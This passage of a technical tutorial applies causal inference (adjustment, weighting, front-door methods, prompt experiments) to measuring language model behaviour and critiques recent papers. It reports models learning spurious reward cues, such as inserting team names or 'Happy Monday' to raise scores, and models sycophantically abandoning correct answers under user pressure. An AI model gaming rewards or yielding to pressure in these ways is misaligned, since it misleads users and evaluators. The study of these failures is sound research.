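Z contains no descendants of X, so setting X does not change Z, and P(z | do(x)) = P(z). Z also blocks every backdoor path, so within a level of Z there is no difference between observing X = x and setting it, and P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z). Substituting both gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

We can estimate every term on the right-hand side from observational data. Epidemiologists have long used the same calculation, called direct standardisation, for example to compare death rates in two towns whose residents differ in age.

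The naive comparison uses P(y | x), which splits in a similar way:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

The two formulas differ only in their weights. The naive formula weights each level of Z by how common it is among cases with X = x, so its weights change with x, while the adjusted formula uses the same weights for every x.

In the running example, Z is popularity alone, half of the questions concern popular subjects, and the model has stored 80% of the popular facts and 20% of the obscure ones. Popular subjects therefore make up 80% of the stored facts and 20% of the facts that are not stored. The naive accuracies are

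stored: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86
not stored: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28

With the adjusted weights of 0.5 and 0.5, they become

stored: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80
not stored: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40

| | Accuracy if stored | Accuracy if not stored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular subjects | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Obscure subjects | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| All questions, naive | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
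| All questions, adjusted | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The naive difference of 0.58 is larger than the effect in either group, so no weighted average of the two effects could equal it. Confounding accounts for 0.18 of the difference, and the remaining 0.40 is the adjusted effect, which is the total effect of storage.

The adjusted effect also depends on the mix of questions. If 90% of the questions concerned obscure subjects, the effect would be 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.48, even though the model had not changed.

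### Regression, weighting and doubly robust estimation

A researcher who has one control variable with two values can fill in the table and calculate the effect from it. With ten control variables, most cells of the table would contain few cases or none, so researchers have to fit a statistical model.

Regression predicts Y from X and Z. The researcher then averages the predictions over the whole dataset, once with X set to 1 and once with X set to 0. The difference between the averages is the effect of X, provided the regression has the right form. Many people skip the averaging and read off the coefficient of X, which Cinelli and colleagues show is safe if the relationship is linear with no interaction between X and Z. Otherwise, the coefficient can differ from the average effect, because a regression without an interaction term weights each group's effect by the group's size times the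 variance of X within it. In the running example, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both groups, so the coefficient equals the true effect of 0.40. If the model had stored 95% of the popular facts, the coefficient would rise to about 0.45, although the true effect would still be 0.40.

Inverse-probability weighting models the input instead. The researcher estimates each case's chance of having its actual input value, given its control variables, and weights the case by one divided by that chance. For 1,000 questions from the running example, the model has stored 400 popular facts and 100 obscure ones. Each popular one gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each obscure one a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so each group counts as 500. The weighted accuracy is 0.80, as in the adjustment formula. The method assumes that the researcher has modelled the chance of storage correctly.

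Doubly robust estimation uses both the regression model and the weighting model, and gives the right answer in large samples if either one is correct. It starts from the regression's predictions and adds a weighted average of the errors. If the researcher's regression leaves out popularity, for example, it might predict an accuracy of 0.86 for every stored fact, when the true accuracy is 0.04 higher for popular facts and 0.16 lower for obscure ones. After weighting, each group counts for half, so the average error is 0.5 × 0.04 − 0.5 × 0.16 = −0.06, and the corrected accuracy is 0.86 − 0.06 = 0.80. The same correction raises the prediction for facts that are not stored from 0.28 to 0.40. If instead the regression is correct and the weights are wrong, the errors average to zero, so the correction leaves the estimate unchanged.

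All of these methods estimate the same formula, so they share its assumptions. If the control variables leave a backdoor path open, a better estimator won't remove the resulting confounding.

### When overlap fails

The formula needs P(y | x, z) for every combination of x and z, so every input value has to occur at every level of the control variables. If the model has stored every popular fact, for example, we can't estimate from the data how often it would guess a popular fact correctly without having stored it.

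Regression still produces an estimate, but a linear model without an interaction applies the 0.50 effect among obscure facts to popular ones too, so its estimate is 0.50 when the true effect is 0.40. Weighting cannot be used because there are no cases to weight. Without further assumptions, the unknown accuracy could be anything from 0 to 1, which puts the overall effect between 0.20 and 0.70. The researcher can report that range or narrow the question to obscure facts, where the effect is 0.50.

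A near failure is also a problem. For example, Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the most popular fifth of the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. If that fifth contains about 430 facts, only about two are not stored. Each of those two would get a weight of about 200, so the estimate would depend heavily on how the model happened to answer the questions about them.

The same assumptions matter for reward models, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses and then use to score a language model's outputs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that confounding is likely when people judge responses to their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask more technical questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. Overlap can't hold literally because no dataset contains every possible text,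 so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require only that the data contain every combination of the features that matter to the judges.

They tested what happens as this condition comes close to failing. They generated preferences with a formula that gave 25% of the weight to a response's truthfulness and 75% to how well it followed instructions, then trained reward models on datasets with different levels of correlation between the two. As the correlation in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples with the same correlation fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on examples with a negative correlation fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. The gap between the two kinds of examples was already 4.8 points when the training data had no correlation, so the correlation doesn't explain all of it. The original dataset had a correlation of 0.63, so the problem is not limited to artificially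 extreme cases.

In a second experiment, one group of simulated judges favored helpfulness and the other favored harmlessness. When each group saw only the kind of prompt it would write itself, every reward model scored just under 55% at predicting a group's preferences on the other group's prompts, where guessing would score 50%. This included a model with an architecture designed to keep the judge's aim separate from the content of the text. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the two kinds of prompt, and the architecture helped most when the confounding was strong but incomplete.

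### The confounder's own coefficient

A regression of correctness on storage and popularity also produces a coefficient for popularity. This coefficient leaves out the effect that popularity has through storage, because the regression holds storage fixed. Researchers often report it as the whole effect of popularity, a mistake epidemiologists call the Table 2 fallacy because medical papers often list the coefficients of all the variables in their second table.

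The equations that Cinelli and colleagues give for the linear case show what the coefficient measures. Write p for the effect of Z on X, q for the effect of X on Y, and r for the direct effect of Z on Y. With standardised variables, the covariance of X and Z is p, that of Y and Z is r + pq, and that of Y and X is q + pr. The coefficient of Z in a regression that also includes X is

[(r + pq) − p(q + pr)] / (1 − p²) = r(1 − p²) / (1 − p²) = r

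The total effect of Z is r + pq, so the coefficient leaves out pq, the part that passes through X.

In the running example, the model correctly answers 84% of questions about popular subjects and 30% of those about obscure subjects, so the total effect of popularity is 0.54. The regression coefficient on popularity is only 0.30. The other 0.24 is the effect that passes through storage, which is the 0.6 increase in the chance of storage multiplied by the 0.40 effect of storage. The same regression gives a total effect for storage and a direct effect for popularity, and its output doesn't label which is which.

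A control variable's coefficient may not be a valid estimate of its direct effect, because controls that remove confounding for one variable in a regression don't necessarily remove it for the others. In the six-variable graph, adjusting for popularity and recency is enough to estimate the effect of storage. But profession affects both popularity and correctness, so the coefficient of popularity will include some of the effect of profession.

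### Adjusting the scores of a reward model

Two papers from 2025 apply these ideas to reward signals. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which a language model proposes several ways to continue a mathematical solution and a process reward model scores each step. The system keeps the highest-scoring solutions, so it can go wrong when the reward model gives a bad step a high score. In one example, a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible, scored 0.973. Song and colleagues found such steps in 49.5% of the cases where the system gave a wrong answer.

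They attribute this to confounding. In their graph, X is the reasoning, Y is its score, and Z is a feature unrelated to correctness, such as a stock phrase or the length of a step. Z affects how the reasoning is written, and the people or programs that labelled the training data gave higher scores to reasoning with that feature, so the path X ← Z → Y is open.

The method first trains a sparse autoencoder on the reward model's activations. This network breaks the activations down into many features, only some of which are active at a time. The method then finds the features that differ most between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps. Finally, it replaces the value of a selected feature with each of a range of values, records the reward model's score each time, and averages the scores.

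Song and colleagues motivate the averaging with the adjustment formula, but then suggest weighting Z = 0 and Z = 1 equally so that neither dominates. The formula weights each value by its actual frequency, P(z), so equal weights match it only if the feature occurs in half of all steps. Equal weights, like any fixed weights, do stop the averaging from depending on whether a particular step has the feature. But they give the average score for a hypothetical population in which half of the steps have the feature.

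The choice of weights can change which step the system picks. Suppose one step scores 0.9 with the feature and 0.3 without it, while another scores 0.7 and 0.6. With equal weights, the averages are 0.60 and 0.65, so the system picks the second step. If the feature occurs in 90% of steps and the weights match that frequency, the averages are 0.84 and 0.69, so it picks the first. The weights would not affect the choice if the feature added the same amount to every score. Song and colleagues use the observed frequencies in their procedure, so the flaw of equal weighting in their explanation does not affect their results.

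A more serious difficulty is that the feature is part of the text being scored. The full text of a step determines whether it contains a given phrase, so each text occurs with only one value of Z and overlap fails completely. Song and colleagues avoid this by editing the activations, but the edited score is not the P(y | x, z) of the formula, which would have to come from labelled examples. Inside the reward model, the text activates the feature and the feature affects the score, so the feature is a mediator. Averaging over its values blocks that path, and the result is closer to a direct effect of the rest of the text than to a total effect with the confounding removed. A developer may well want this from a reward model, but the backdoor criterion doesn't justify it.

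They also choose the features by correlation alone. A feature that is more active in wrong steps with high scores could represent a stylistic habit, but it could also represent a difficult type of problem on which the reward model makes more mistakes.

Song and colleagues tested the method on every combination of three language models, two reward models and two sets of mathematical problems, MATH and GSM8K. Accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, by between 0.3 and 3.6 percentage points. The average rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Editing the selected features lowered the scores of high-scoring wrong steps by about 0.04 on average, while editing random features changed scores very little. This is good evidence that the selected features affect the scores, but not that they are confounders. The paper reports no error bars, so the smallest gains may be noise.

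### Subtracting the confounder from the reward

*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) considers companies that want to train a model on records of how past texts performed, such as how many readers clicked on each headline. A rental site's records might show that listings with "affordable" in the title get more bookings, but cheap listings would get more bookings anyway. A model trained on those records could learn to describe luxury properties as affordable.

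Loghmani used answers from a question-and-answer site for academics to show that training can pick up this kind of pattern. Answers posted on Mondays received higher scores, probably because the site had more visitors early in the week. He added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a small model on the data. After training to imitate the answers, the model used "Happy" in 13.7% of its responses, about the share of answers posted on Mondays. After further training to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair, it used the word in 21.2%. The increase came from a slight imbalance in the training pairs. Among pairs with exactly one Monday answer, that answer was preferred in 958 and rejected in 887.

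Records like these can still be useful. Loghmani used headline tests from the news site Upworthy, which had shown different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen readers. A model trained on the test results scored 0.82 at ranking new pairs of headlines, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model trained on just one headline from each test, as if no experiment had taken place, scored 0.74. The second model also had only about a quarter as many headlines to learn from, so confounding doesn't explain the whole gap. Loghmani found that the settings that did best on held-out records differed from those that did best on real experiments. The held-out records contain the same seasonal patterns as the training data, so a model that has learned those patterns does well on them.

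His method, DeconfoundLM, assumes that performance is a sum of two parts plus noise:

y = g(text, other features) + h(confounders) + noise

It estimates h, subtracts it from y, and trains the reward model on the remainder. If modelling y as g + h is correct, this agrees with the adjustment formula, because averaging g + h over the distribution of the confounders gives g plus a constant, which does not affect which text scores highest. But if the confounder changes the size of the text's effect, subtraction is not enough. In the running example, storage has an effect of 0.30 for popular subjects and 0.50 for obscure ones, so no single correction for popularity would work for both.

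Loghmani tested the correction on simulated performance scores, because with real records he could not tell how much of a pattern was confounding. He took real sports headlines and set each one's score to its sentiment (how positive it is) plus 0.1 times the topic's popularity, plus noise. In one version, popularity depended only on which region's teams the headline mentioned, with East Coast teams the most popular. In the other, popularity also fell steeply as sentiment rose, to imitate sad events that draw large audiences. He then trained language models to write headlines that the reward model would score highly, and measured the sentiment of 3,000 headlines from each model.

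| What the reward model learned from | Mean sentiment, popularity unrelated to sentiment | Mean sentiment, popularity falling with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Observed score | 0.727 | 0.493 |
| Observed score, with popularity added to the prompt | 0.802 | 0.494 |
| Observed score, with popularity added to the final layer | 0.822 | 0.521 |
| Observed score minus the estimated effect of popularity | 0.842 | 0.850 |

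Before this training, the mean sentiment was 0.476. The correction also stopped the model from inserting team names to raise its score. When popularity was unrelated to sentiment, the model trained on the observed score mentioned East Coast teams in about 1,190 of the 3,000 headlines, while the model trained with the correction mentioned them in about 531.

Giving the reward model the popularity figure should also have worked, since that is ordinary regression adjustment and the true relationship was linear. It probably failed in the harder version because of poor overlap. Popularity there depended so strongly on sentiment that headlines with the same popularity differed little in sentiment, so the reward model had few useful comparisons. DeconfoundLM avoided this problem by estimating the effect of popularity separately, with an instrumental variable (one that affects the outcome only by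 changing popularity).

The simulation is flawed because its equations calculate popularity from the headline itself, which makes popularity a mediator. In the harder version, raising sentiment by 1 adds 1 to the score directly but lowers popularity by 10.5, which subtracts 1.05 from the score, so the total effect of sentiment is −0.05. If we take the equations literally, the model trained on the observed score was right to leave sentiment almost unchanged, and DeconfoundLM recovered the direct effect of 1. Loghmani interprets the news event as determining both the tone of the headline and the size of the audience, in which case popularity is a confounder and the correction is appropriate. Both interpretations fit the same data, so to choose between them a publisher would have to know whether rewriting a headline changes the popularity of its topic.

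## Intervening on the confounder or the input

In the six-variable graph, conditioning on popularity alone gave a biased estimate because popularity was both a confounder and a collider. Also conditioning on recency or profession removed the bias. A researcher who can measure neither may still be able to run an experiment that fixes the confounder, do(Z = z), or sets the input, do(X = x).

### Fixing the confounder

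If an experimenter sets Z to the same value in every case, Z can no longer make X and Y vary together. X still varies for reasons unrelated to Z, and this variation reveals its effect:

effect at level z = E[Y | do(Z = z), X = 1] − E[Y | do(Z = z), X = 0]

In the running example, whether the model has stored a fact (X) depends on the subject's popularity (Z) and on background factors such as how late in training the fact came up. If a researcher made every subject popular, storage would raise accuracy by 0.30, and if they made every subject obscure, it would raise accuracy by 0.50. Half of the questions are about popular subjects and half are about obscure ones, so the average effect is 0.40, which matches the adjusted figure. A researcher can't make a famous person obscure, but they can train a model on invented subjects and choose how many documents mention each one.

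Fixing popularity gives the same numbers here as conditioning on it, because nothing in the three-variable graph causes popularity. The two can differ once we add recency (A) and profession (B) as hidden causes:

X ← A → Z ← B → Y, together with Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y

Suppose that half of all subjects are recent and half are singers, independently, and that a subject is popular if it is recent, a singer, or both. Among popular subjects, the model has stored the facts about older ones but not about recent ones. Storing a fact has no effect on accuracy, because the model correctly answers 90% of questions about popular singers and 60% of those about other popular subjects whether or not it has stored the fact.

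A researcher who conditions on popularity sees three equally common kinds of subject: recent singers, recent non-singers and older singers. The stored facts all concern older singers, so accuracy on them is 90%. Half of the recent subjects are singers, so accuracy on the facts that are not stored is 75%. The estimated effect is therefore 0.15, although the true effect is zero. If the researcher instead makes every subject popular, the comparison also includes older non-singers. Half of the subjects in each group are then singers, accuracy is 75% in both, and the estimated effect is zero. The intervention removes the bias because it cuts the arrows from A and B into Z, so Z is no longer a collider.

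Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. It implies that fixing Z and conditioning on Z give the same result if, once every arrow out of Z is deleted, conditioning on X blocks every remaining path between Z and Y. The three-variable graph meets this condition because the deletion leaves Z with no arrows. In the larger graph, the path Z ← B → Y stays open, so the condition fails.

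Fixing Z removes only the confounding that passes through Z. If clearly written facts were both easier to store and easier to guess, clarity would still confound storage and correctness at every level of popularity. The method also needs overlap, meaning that X must still vary once Z is fixed.

### Randomising the input

Setting the input removes every arrow into X, including the one from Z and those from confounders nobody has thought of. Suppose a researcher invents one fact about each of 1,000 real people, half of them popular, and teaches a model a random 500 of these facts. If recall and guessing work as in the running example, the model correctly answers 80% of the questions about taught facts and 40% of the others. The researcher gets this difference of 0.40 without measuring popularity.

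Randomisation balances the two groups only on average. With 500 facts in each group, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.40 ± 0.055. The result is also a total effect, so it includes any effect that passes through the model's written reasoning.

The researcher controls which facts are taught, but not whether they are stored. If teaching succeeded for a random 70% of the facts, the difference between the groups would be 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28, which is the effect of teaching. The taught facts that are stored are probably the easier ones, so dropping the rest to correct for this would bring confounding back.

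Several published experiments use nearly this design to answer other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) taught a model one subset of invented facts by continuing its pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on large amounts of text) and withheld another subset. It tested whether later training on unfamiliar facts makes a model get familiar ones wrong. The same split could be used to measure the effect of teaching, if facts are assigned to the subsets at random.

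Invented facts have to be new to the model, but they can be easy to guess. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) used a language model to rewrite Wikipedia passages with new names for the people, countries and events, and instructed it to keep the text plausible. A model might guess some plausible facts without having seen them, so the experiment needs the untaught group as a baseline.

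*Rewriting History* (2025) added or removed pretraining documents relevant to particular real facts. Adding documents consistently promoted learning and removing them suppressed it, but the model still didn't learn some facts after the additions and still knew others after the removals. The number of relevant documents is therefore a poor proxy for whether a model has stored a fact.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) adjusted how many copies of a few invented texts it inserted during training to keep a 1-billion-parameter model's knowledge of them near a target. This is a good way to make a model learn something but a bad way to measure how much each copy helps. A procedure that inserts more copies when the model is doing badly will give the hardest texts the most copies, so difficulty confounds the relationship between the number of copies and what the model learns.

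The timing of the test also matters, because an input's effect can fade during training. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compared training runs that used the same random seed and data order and differed in only one row of a 256-row batch. The row had a measurable effect shortly after it entered training, but not at the end. The early effect was 1.6 times the smallest effect the experiment could have detected at the final step, so the experiment would have detected it there if it had lasted at that size.

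### Prompts that the experimenter writes

Changing a model's prompt takes almost no effort, while teaching the model new facts takes a lot. Changing the prompt also avoids the usual source of confounding, a variable that affects both the input and the output, as when a patient's health affects both the choice of treatment and the recovery. A model's answer depends on the prompt, the weights and any randomness in sampling, but the weights are fixed after training and don't influence what the experimenter types. If the experimenter chooses the prompt without reference to the weights or the randomness, no backdoor path leads from the prompt as a whole to the answer.

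The experimenter can lose this advantage by discarding prompts after seeing the answers, because this selects on a consequence of the prompt. Letting the model under test write the prompts is also risky, because its weights then affect both the prompt and the answer.

Prompts from ordinary users lack this protection. Suppose a model answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones correctly, whatever opinion the user states. Users state a wrong opinion with 10% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, and the two kinds of question are equally common. The model is then right on 56% of prompts with a wrong opinion and 78% of prompts without one. An analyst of the chat logs might conclude that wrong opinions mislead the model, although they have no effect.

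Even in a prompt that the experimenter wrote, the features of the text can confound one another. Adding the sentence "I'm a doctor and I think the answer is B" introduces an opinion (C), but it also makes the prompt longer, mentions a profession and repeats one of the options. If F stands for these other changes, the edit is a common cause of C and F, which opens a backdoor path:

C ← edit → F → Y

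Comparing the two prompts correctly measures the effect of the edit, but it measures the effect of the opinion only if the edit did not change F or F does not affect the output.

A prompt experiment starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one cue and have the same right answer. A third version, with a neutral sentence of the same length in place of the cue, shows how much adding any sentence would change the answer.

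The researcher then has to check that nothing else changed. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows one way to do this for edits that insert a word. Its procedure labels each word's part of speech, finds places where grammar permits an insertion and draws a word of the right kind from a dictionary, excluding technical or inappropriate terms. Because grammatical sentences can still be nonsense, it then ranks the candidates by how natural they sound. For edits that add an opinion or change a name, a person should also confirm that the correct answer hasn't changed.

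Next, the researcher repeats the comparison over many questions and several wordings of the cue. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens*, found that wording alone can matter a lot. They had a model continue a prompt until it produced a target answer, such as "relativity" after "he learned the theory of". They then paraphrased the words before the answer, in this case to "he studied the principle of". The odds of the target answer fell by a factor of more than 2.7 in 82.4% of samples for LLaMA 2-7B and in 52.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

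Huang and colleagues suggest that the model may intentionally use such phrases to hint at the answer. But they kept only samples in which the target appeared within 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they had selected the original wordings, but not the paraphrases, for having led to the answer. We should expect some fall in probability from that selection. All of their percentages are multiples of one seventeenth, so there may have been as few as 17 samples. The result is still a good reason to use more than one wording.

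Repeating a single pair more times cannot replace testing different pairs. In *Learned, Then Lost*, two training passages differed in their immediate effect with a t-statistic of 13.92, which would normally be overwhelming evidence. But according to the paper, the runs were identical up to that step, so there was almost no noise, and two passages differing only in punctuation would also have passed the test.

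Finally, the researcher reports the size of the effect with its uncertainty. Suppose a misleading opinion turns 60 of 400 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. The effect on accuracy is −0.10, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.14 to −0.06. The researcher should also report both kinds of change, because the opinion affected 20% of the answers, not just 10%. If the model picks its words at random, some answers would change even if the researcher sent the same prompt twice, so the researcher should measure that rate as well.

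### Whether the edits changed only the cue

*Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies how social information such as gender affects a model's decisions. It attributes the association between gender and occupation in training text to selection. In the paper's causal graph, the two have no common cause, but they appear related in the training text because people have written more about male executives and female secretaries than about female executives and male secretaries.

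In their graph, gender can affect the decision through two routes inside the model. One passes through the representation of text that mentions gender. The other passes through the representation of the facts of the situation, because the occupations in those facts have become associated with gender. They point out that a prompt intervenes only on the text, so it cannot set these internal representations to chosen values.

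The main test used WinoBias, a dataset of sentences in which the model has to decide whom a pronoun refers to. In one, a driver offers a teacher a lift "but she had an accident on the way". Each sentence has a version with "he" and one with "she", and the correct answer fits the gender stereotype in one version and goes against it in the other. The difference in accuracy between the two versions measures the effect of gender.

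Li and colleagues tried to reduce this difference with a prompt that first asks a question without gender, namely whether the driver or the teacher is more likely to have had the accident. It then gives the model its own answer, adds that both occupations are equally likely to be male or female, and asks the original question. These are the accuracies on the harder sentences, which require knowledge of the world:

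| Model | Prompt | Against stereotype | With stereotype | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 63.0% | 94.0% | 31.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Two-part | 72.7% | 84.7% | 11.9 |
| Claude 2 | Ordinary | 67.6% | 92.1% | 24.6 |
| Claude 2 | Two-part | 74.1% | 75.2% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 82.5% | 98.0% | 15.5 |
| GPT-4 | Two-part | 94.6% | 96.7% | 2.2 |

All of these models are now old, but the edit is about as clean as an edit to text can be, because it changes one word and leaves the right answer the same. Li and colleagues also corrected some 400 grammatical mistakes in the dataset and removed 60 examples that human readers found ambiguous. Their error analysis is weaker because they dropped cases in which the model refused to choose. If the pronoun affects refusals, dropping them means selecting on a consequence of the cue.

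The two-part prompt changes several things at once, so its parts were tested separately. On sentences that go against the stereotype, GPT-4 answered both the gender-free question and the original one correctly in 69% of cases with the ordinary prompt. Adding only the statement about occupations raised this to 71%, and adding only the gender-free question raised it to 91%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from getting the model to work out the facts first. An instruction to ignore gender did not help Claude 2 when used alone, as the gap was 27.8 points, slightly larger than with no instruction.

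They also offer a theorem stating that their strategies, if fully successful, make the decision independent of gender. The conditions require only that each of the two representations feeding the decision be independent of gender, but the theorem needs the pair to be jointly independent of it. Suppose each representation is a fair coin toss for both women and men, but the two always match for women and always differ for men. Each is independent of gender, yet a decision based on whether they match depends completely on gender.

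In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) removed a cue instead of changing it. They replaced the variable names in causal reasoning questions with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂. A model that reasons from the stated probabilities should give the same answer, while one that relies on familiar associations should do worse. They tested 14 models. On CLadder, a set of yes-or-no questions that supply the necessary probabilities, the five smaller models lost an average of 7.6 percentage points on questions about interventions (95% interval 6.4 to 8.8), and the nine larger ones lost 6.7.

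Accuracy on CLadder fell most for topics on which people have strong beliefs. It fell by 21.3 points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 on questions about smoking, but rose by 8.8 on questions about water. This is good evidence that models draw on associations with the names.

But the edit sometimes changed more than the names. In one example that Yu and Zhou print, "freckles" becomes X₃ in the description, but the final question is about the chance of X₂, which stands for "treatment". In another, the description still has "drink coffee" while the question has "X₂ coffee", so the model has to infer that X₂ means drinking. They chose the examples where the model's confidence dropped most, so faulty edits are probably overrepresented among them. Even so, some of the 7.6 points may come from questions that the edit damaged.

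The problem is more serious on the other two benchmarks, CRASS and e-CARE, which test common sense and supply no probabilities, and where the edit replaced every noun. The smaller models that gave varied answers lost 27.0 points on CRASS and 11.1 on e-CARE, and the larger models lost 29.6 and 18.0. A person who read that somebody had dropped an X₁ on an X₂ could not say whether it broke. These losses show that the nouns carry information any competent reasoner would need to answer.

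Yu and Zhou argue that general difficulty cannot explain the loss on CLadder, because the same edit had almost no effect on its purely observational questions or on questions that already used made-up words. But the smaller models scored only 50.8% on the observational questions with the original names, where guessing would score 50%, and they were also near chance on the questions with made-up words. The edit could not have lowered their accuracy much on either set, so neither comparison rules out general difficulty.

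In the third study, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) pressured models to change their judgments. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the truth. The models judged whether the causal reasoning in 304 short scenarios was valid or flawed. In one version, the user said that the conclusion seemed obvious and that colleagues agreed. In another, the user told the model that its first answer might not be accurate and asked it to think again.

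The stated opinion had almost no effect on most models, while the request to think again had a large one:

| Model | Correct at first | Correct afterwards | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 87% | 21% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 85% | 13% | 65% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98% | 62% | 38% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97% | 27% | 75% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82% | 21% | 76% | 5% |

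Some of these percentages are based on very few cases. GPT-4-Turbo gave only six wrong answers at first and corrected two of them, so the 95% confidence interval for its 33% correction rate runs from about 4% to 78%.

Neither version isolates its cue. The neutral prompt asks whether the reasoning is valid or flawed. The version with the opinion asks "Do you agree with me that this causal reasoning is VALID?" and tells the model to answer "flawed" if the user is making a mistake. The opinion may make the model more likely to agree while the invitation to disagree makes it less likely, so an effect near zero could be the sum of two larger, opposing effects. The request to think again combines an expression of doubt with a second chance to answer. A control that repeated the question would show how many answers change without any expression of doubt.

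### Ignoring cues and using knowledge

A model that ignores a cue isn't necessarily answering from knowledge. When Yu and Zhou replaced the nouns in CRASS and e-CARE, Qwen2.5-7B lost no accuracy, making it the best model they tested as measured by sensitivity to names. Its accuracy didn't change because it gave the same answer to every question.

A gap can also shrink because the model gets worse. With the two-part prompt, Claude 2's accuracy rose by 6.5 points on sentences that go against the stereotype but fell by 17 points on those that fit it, so its average accuracy fell from about 80% to 75%. Adding an instruction not to use gender brought the average back to 79% with almost the same gap, 1.0. When Yu and Zhou gave five small models worked examples, the accuracy lost by removing names fell from 7.0 to 1.4 points, but mostly because accuracy with the original names had dropped.

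Li and colleagues' gender-free question tests the relevant knowledge separately. If a model answers it correctly but gets the original question wrong, they attribute the error to gender bias. If it gets both wrong, they attribute the error to a lack of knowledge. If it gets only the original right, it may have used the stereotype. With the two-part prompt, GPT-3.5 got both questions wrong for 16.6% of the sentences that go against the stereotype, and only the original wrong for 10.6%. Removing the gender bias would therefore fix fewer than half of its remaining errors. The figures for the ordinary prompt need more caution because they imply an accuracy of 48% for GPT-3.5, while the main results give 63%.

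Chang's two rates of change serve a similar purpose. A model that gave way to any challenge would abandon right and wrong answers equally often, while a model that rechecked its work would mostly correct wrong ones. GPT-5.2 fits the second description. GPT-3.5 appears to fit it even better, but a shift toward answering "flawed" when challenged could also explain its result. If most of the scenarios contain flawed reasoning, that shift would correct many errors without any rechecking, and a shift toward "valid" would produce Haiku's pattern. Reporting the rates separately for valid and flawed scenarios would help to show which explanation is right.

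Some changes to a prompt should change the answer. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To answer correctly, a model must accept the premise and use its stored knowledge that the tower is in Paris. A model that ignored the premise and relied only on stored knowledge would answer "France". On yes-or-no questions about causes, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when the premise contradicted what they had learned, but both did well when the premise was irrelevant. The premise about Paris is not a cue in the sense used here, because it affects which answer is correct.

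Testing whether an answer is knowledge-driven therefore takes two interventions, one on the cue and one on the stored knowledge. A researcher can teach a random half of a set of invented facts and, independently, add a misleading opinion to a random half of the questions. Three invented models show why both are necessary:

| | Not taught, no opinion | Not taught, opinion | Taught, no opinion | Taught, opinion |
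|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The opinion doesn't affect Models A and B, but only A uses what it was taught. The opinion lowers Model C's accuracy by 0.20, but teaching raises it by 0.40, as in Model A. With a prompt experiment alone, A and B would look alike, and C would look like the model that does not use its knowledge. The second intervention requires training the model, so researchers who can only send prompts have to rely on indirect evidence about what it has stored.

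## When the confounder cannot be observed

Often a researcher can neither measure a confounder nor run an experiment that removes it. For example, they might have logs of which facts a model had stored and which questions it answered correctly, but no record of how popular each subject was. They then have to make an assumption in place of the missing measurement. Front-door adjustment and instrumental variables both require an extra variable with a particular position in the causal graph. Sensitivity analysis doesn't need one, but it gives a range of possible effects instead of a single estimate.

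### Front-door adjustment

Front-door adjustment uses a mediator to get around the hidden confounder. As before, X is whether the model has a fact stored, M whether its written reasoning mentions the fact, and Y whether it answers correctly. U is the subject's popularity, which nobody recorded. Suppose that a stored fact can affect the answer only by appearing in the reasoning. The graph is

X → M → Y
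X ← U → Y

The method is Pearl's. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, list its three conditions:

- every causal path from X to Y passes through M;
- no backdoor path from X to M is open;
- X blocks every backdoor path from M to Y.

In this invented example, the model has stored half of the facts:

| | Chance that the reasoning mentions the fact | Chance of a correct answer if it does | Chance of a correct answer if it does not |
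|---|---|---|---|
| Fact stored (X = 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fact not stored (X = 0) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

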